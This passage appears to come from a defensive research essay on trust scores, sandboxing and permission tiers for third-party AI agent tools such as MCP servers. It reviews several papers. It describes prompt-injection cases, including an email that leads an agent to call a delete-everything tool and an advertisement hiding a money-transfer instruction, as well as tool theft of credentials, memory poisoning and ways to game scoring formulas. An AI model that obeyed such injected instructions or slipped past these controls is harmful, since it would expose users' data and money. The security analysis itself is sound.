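The rule works only if p is a real probability, which many published scores are not. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper about sorting security alerts, warns that thresholds based on uncalibrated scores may not match the actual risk. For example, Kumar and colleagues score MCP servers on a scale whose ends are set by the least and most risky servers in the collection, then divide the scale into five equal bands. If someone adds a much worse server to the collection, a server in the middle band can move to a safer band even if its code hasn't changed. Reviewers can use these bands to decide which servers to inspect first, but not as a value for p.

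### One tool, a web page and a payroll file

Suppose a local tool that fetches web pages and transfers files has an honesty score of 99.5 per cent. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Call | Benefit | Possible loss | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | $0.50 | $20 | $0.10 | Allow |
| Send the payroll file to the accountant, without limits | $5 | $200,000 | $1,000 | Refuse |
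| Send the same file from a sandbox | $5 | $800 | $4 | Allow |

A malicious tool given the web page could learn what the company reads or return false text, while one given the payroll file could steal every employee's salary and bank details. The unlimited payroll call would pass only if p were below 5/200,000, which requires an honesty score above 99.9975 per cent.

In the last row, the sandbox lets the tool connect only to the accountant's server, and a temporary password lets it add files to one folder. If a malicious tool would still have a 0.3 per cent chance of getting the data out, and repairing a spoiled upload would cost $200, the possible loss falls to 0.003 × 200,000 + 200 = $800, even though the tool is as likely to be malicious as before.

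The decision now depends on the quality of the sandbox. If the chance of escape were 1 per cent, the expected loss would be $11 and the company should refuse the call. The limit also has to suit the tool. With an email tool, for example, the company would have to restrict recipients instead of network addresses.

A remote tool should get less access than a local tool with the same score, because a sandbox on the user's computer can't limit what the remote tool's publisher does with a payroll file sent to it. The user can only limit the risk by giving the tool weaker credentials or less data, such as payroll totals without names or bank details.

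### Permission tiers

A company can sort tools into tiers and work out the expected loss once per tier, for the worst call that tier allows, because nobody can work it out for every call. The table shows one possible set of tiers for local tools, and its numbers would need adjusting with experience.

| Tier | What the tool may do | Evidence needed to enter | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing, and the model never sees its description | None, since every new tool starts here | A reviewer identifies the publisher and the exact version; a version confirmed as malicious stays here |
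| Isolated trial | Run in a sandbox with invented data and fake credentials | A known publisher account, a fixed version and no flag from a strict scanner | Any use of a fake credential or connection to an undeclared address |
| Limited data | Handle public or low-value data and reach listed addresses | Code that matches the description, and 200 clean trial calls with realistic data | Wider authority, a new owner or host, or an unexplained connection |
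| Approval for each call | Handle private data after a person has approved the exact input | Two months of clean use, with a log that would show hidden effects | One unrequested recipient, file change or use of a credential |
| Routine use | Handle private data up to a fixed value without asking | A benefit above the expected loss for the worst permitted call, and an alarm that has caught planted violations | Any event that ends the tier above, or a failure of the log or alarm |

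Approval reduces the danger from a malicious tool because the tool receives less private data, and only items that someone has chosen, but it doesn't show what the tool will do with that data.

A closed remote tool can't meet the code requirement for limited data. A user might still let it handle public information, but should not promote it beyond that unless an independent record, such as the user's own mailbox log, would show its hidden effects.

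*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) defines similar trust states for AI tools that manage mobile phone networks. A restricted tool must go through a period of monitored use before it returns to full trust, and a failing tool is fully revoked within a fixed number of steps. The monitoring rule suits third-party tools in general, but revoking in steps is too slow after a confirmed theft, which should send a tool straight to the refuse tier.

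### After a sudden downgrade

The company first blocks the tool for every agent, cancels calls that are waiting for approval, and removes the tool's description from the agents' context. If the tool runs locally, someone also has to stop the program and save a copy of its package and logs for reviewers before deleting the tool.

A thief can use a stolen password without the tool, so the company next revokes credentials. It lists every key the tool could have read, including keys in files the tool had no reason to open, and cancels each one at the service that issued it. Deleting a key from the user's computer would leave the thief's copy working. The company should issue replacements only to machines where the tool no longer runs, or the tool could steal those too.

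To find the people affected, investigators search the logs from the first harmful version onwards. If nobody knows when the harm began, they can start from the last version a reviewer cleared. They record whose data the tool handled and where that data went, so the company can tell those people what to change. They also check what the tool wrote, because false records in an agent's memory can cause harm after the tool is removed.

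Sharma and colleagues automate part of this search. Their system traces the services and settings a tool influenced during a chosen period and ranks them for review. It also notifies other companies whose agents use the tool. In their simulations, these notices let other companies react almost immediately instead of hours later. But the notices go out only after the tool's operator has noticed a problem, and a malicious operator would not send one.

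### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Permissions need a client that enforces them, but MCP has no standard way for a client to record which servers it may use or how sensitive the data sent to each may be. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that adds both without changing MCP's messages. Metere's company, Enclawed, uses the system in its own agent software.

A server publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address. The document states the server's identity, its version and the most sensitive data it is cleared to handle, on a scale such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. The client has its own list of trusted signing keys and the levels each key's owner may approve. Before the first call, it checks that it trusts the key, that the key is approved for the stated level and that the signature is genuine. It also checks that the server's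 level is high enough for the task:

rank(server) ≥ rank(task)

If the signed document names particular hosts, the client also checks that the server is on one of them.

The client also has a closed list of permitted tools for each server. In Metere's main example, an agent may use Google's Gmail server to list labels, search messages and create drafts. If text in an email leads the agent to call a tool that deletes everything, the client refuses the call before sending anything. Any tool the server adds later stays blocked until someone puts it on the list. The strict version of the software refuses a server that fails the checks, while the open version gives a warning. Both versions record these decisions in a log that reveals later tampering.

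Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the client rejected all of them. The client accepts only exact names and the model had no trusted signing key, so this result is less impressive than it looks. A smaller set of tests was more useful because it exposed an earlier flaw in how the client tied a document to its server's host, which Metere then fixed.

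Metere acknowledges that the system can't stop an approved server from misusing a permitted tool. If send_email is permitted, for example, the server can still add a hidden recipient. Google doesn't publish the signed document, so the Gmail example relies on an approval that Enclawed signed itself. The system also lacks separate clearances for individual tools and an online way to revoke a compromised signing key, which Metere leaves to future work. A company can cut off a server by deleting it from its own list, but this doesn't alert other companies that trust the same signature.

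A signed clearance records a decision, and a trust score could give the signer grounds for making it. For example, a company might sign a server's clearance for internal data only after the server's tools have reached the approval tier.

### The trust-authorization mismatch

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, argue that many attacks succeed for the same reason. An agent keeps its permissions even when the grounds for trusting it have changed, for example after it has read a malicious web page. They call this the trust-authorization mismatch, and propose calculating a safety margin before each action:

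safety margin = T / R

T is trust, the product of several scores between 0 and 1, including the reliability of the agent's information and the tool's origin. R is risk, also from 0 to 1. It is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread. If the margin is high, the agent acts alone. If it is moderate, the agent asks the user, and if it is low, the system blocks the action.

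In one example from the survey by Shi, Du and colleagues, an advertisement contains hidden instructions for an agent to transfer money. The trust scores multiply to T = 0.027 and the risk is 1, so the margin is 0.027, below the required 1.5. The system then asks the user for confirmation, although the survey's own bands call for blocking an action with such a low margin. No action with a risk of 1 could reach the threshold, because T can't exceed 1. The researchers assigned these numbers by hand, so the examples show how the method works but don't measure how often it would be right.

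Taking the highest of the three risk ratings is a good feature because an irreversible action stays high-risk even if the data is public. But dividing trust by risk works badly for tools that are probably honest. A tool with a 0.5 per cent chance of malice has an honesty score of 0.995, and one with a 10 per cent chance has a score of 0.90. Their safety margins differ by about a tenth, while their expected losses differ by a factor of 20.

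The survey also contains a proof that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. Shi, Du and colleagues conclude that fixed permissions can't keep agents safe. The proof doesn't establish this, because a sandbox can block a forbidden deletion without predicting whether the agent will attempt it. Their argument is stronger for permitted actions, because an agent allowed to read email can use that permission to summarise a meeting or to collect password-reset links.

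### Whether strict limits make scores unnecessary

A tool that can't reach the network, the user's files or any credentials can't steal those files or credentials, whoever wrote it. Strict limits don't require anyone to judge a publisher's character, and an attacker can't loosen them by behaving well for 300 calls. On this view, the effort spent on scoring would be better spent on sandboxes.

The expected-loss rule supports this for many calls. If an unexamined tool has a 2 per cent chance of being malicious, the user can allow any call whose possible loss is less than 50 times its benefit. The web page in the earlier example passes, since $20 is less than 50 × $0.50, so its reader doesn't need a score. But the payroll upload from the sandbox fails, because 2 per cent of $800 is $16 and the benefit is only $5. It becomes acceptable only after vetting has reduced the chance of malice to 0.5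 per cent.

Limits also can't remove the access that many useful tools need to work. An email tool has to read and send messages, and somebody has to choose which tool gets the mailbox password. A company that chooses by brand or number of downloads is already using an informal, and probably poor, trust score.

Strict limits can also stop agents from doing their work. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) compared their system, RATION, with 13 defences against prompt injection and found that the rivals often gained security by restricting legitimate actions. RATION blocks calls that break the user's explicit instructions, such as an email to the wrong recipient. It is less strict about unusual activity. If an agent makes more calls or changes, or processes more text, than in 95 per cent of earlier runs of similar tasks, RATION holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider. On the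 hardest of four benchmarks, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent without lowering the share of tasks completed.

After each warning, RATION raises the limit by half, so an agent that continues through five warnings ends up with 7.6 times the original limit. Du and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and RATION checks only the calls an agent proposes, not what the tool then does.

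Limits on a tool's access and trust scores are more useful together. Limits should come first wherever they are easy to apply, because they reduce the harm from a wrong score. The score then matters most for the access the tool needs to work.

### Replaying past incidents

A tester can check a score by replaying dated incidents. For each past day, the tester calculates the score using only the evidence available then, and compares it with what people later discovered. For example, a replay of postmark-mcp for 17 September 2025 could use the new release and the 15 before it, but not Koi's later report.

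Later knowledge can easily leak into such a test. A scanner's current rules may include a rule written in response to the attack, and a language model trained since then may recognise the package's name. The tester should therefore use old versions of the scanners and disguise the names. Anyone who adjusts the formula should do so using earlier incidents and test it on later ones, keeping each campaign in one group. One actor produced more than half of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, so without this grouping a score could do well just by matching that actor's template.

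The tester also needs honest tools from the same period for the replay. Kraishan's registry census could supply some of the data, because its version records have publication dates and include 37,160 changes from one version to the next. The tester would have to add tool definitions, old source code and the names of known malicious servers. Kraishan also found 2,548 servers whose source repositories had disappeared. Leaving these servers out of the test could make a score look better than it is, because publishers sometimes delete malicious code after someone discovers it.

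A test of the score should first report calibration, which is how well the predicted chances match what happened. Of 1,000 tools each given a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, about 10 should turn out to be malicious. Even if exactly 10 do, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Much smaller chances are practically impossible to check. The payroll call without limits required a chance below 0.0025 per cent, or one malicious tool in 40,000, and the official registry had only about 20,000 servers in all.

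Undiscovered malicious tools can make accurate scores look too high. If investigators find only half of the malicious tools, then among tools correctly given a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, only about 0.5 per cent will be known to be malicious. A scorer who halves the estimates to match will understate the danger.

The tester should also report false alarms, as the number of honest tools suspended each month and how long each was unavailable. The last measure is exposed calls, the number made between a tool's first harmful version and its downgrade. This measure can change which score looks better. Suppose ten tools turn malicious, and each would handle 5,000 calls before the public learned of it.

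| | Malicious tools caught early | Calls before each early catch | Total calls exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 8 of 10 | 3,000 | 34,000 |
| Score B | 6 of 10 | 50 | 20,300 |

Score A catches more tools, but Score B exposes fewer calls because it reacts sooner. Evaluators should also compare both with a simple rule that suspends a tool only when a public incident report appears, which would expose 50,000 calls here.

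### Publishers who know the formula

A replay of past attacks will probably make a new score look better than it is, because those attackers weren't trying to beat it. In a second test, a team should get the full formula and a budget, and try to get a tool into each tier. The tool can have a harmless payload, such as sending a marked fake file to the tester's own server. The tester then reports the cheapest route to each tier, how long it took, and how many calls the tool handled before the downgrade.

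A registry has to compare the cost of reaching a tier with what a thief would gain from all users, even though each user can apply the expected-loss rule to their own loss. Suppose the team needs $300 and six weeks to reach the limited-data tier, where a malicious tool could steal data worth $1 from each user. One user would consider that a small risk, but a thief with 10,000 users would make $10,000.

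### What published scores have been tested on

No research paper appears to report testing a trust score for AI tools both by replaying dated incidents and by having people who know the formula attack it. Companies and registries may have tested their own scores privately.

The published evaluations are narrower in scope. *KYA* (2026) presents a risk score for AI agents and bases the score's default weights on governance literature, internal attack exercises and expert judgement. It describes calibrating the score with real operating data as its most important future work. The default weights in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* also reflect its developer's priorities rather than measured rates of malice.

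*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* tested a risk score on servers built for the test. One server that could run any code it received scored 0 out of 100 when the auditing program only read its source code, and 65.3 when the program also ran the server. This is good evidence that running a tool can reveal dangerous abilities, but not of how often a real tool with that score is malicious. Zhou and colleagues likewise tested MCPShield on known malicious servers, without replaying the history of real ones.

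A registry could keep hindsight out of the test by publishing its scores every day, with a timestamp and the version of the formula. After a year, anyone could compare those scores with the incidents discovered since, and the registry could not have adjusted its old scores to match.
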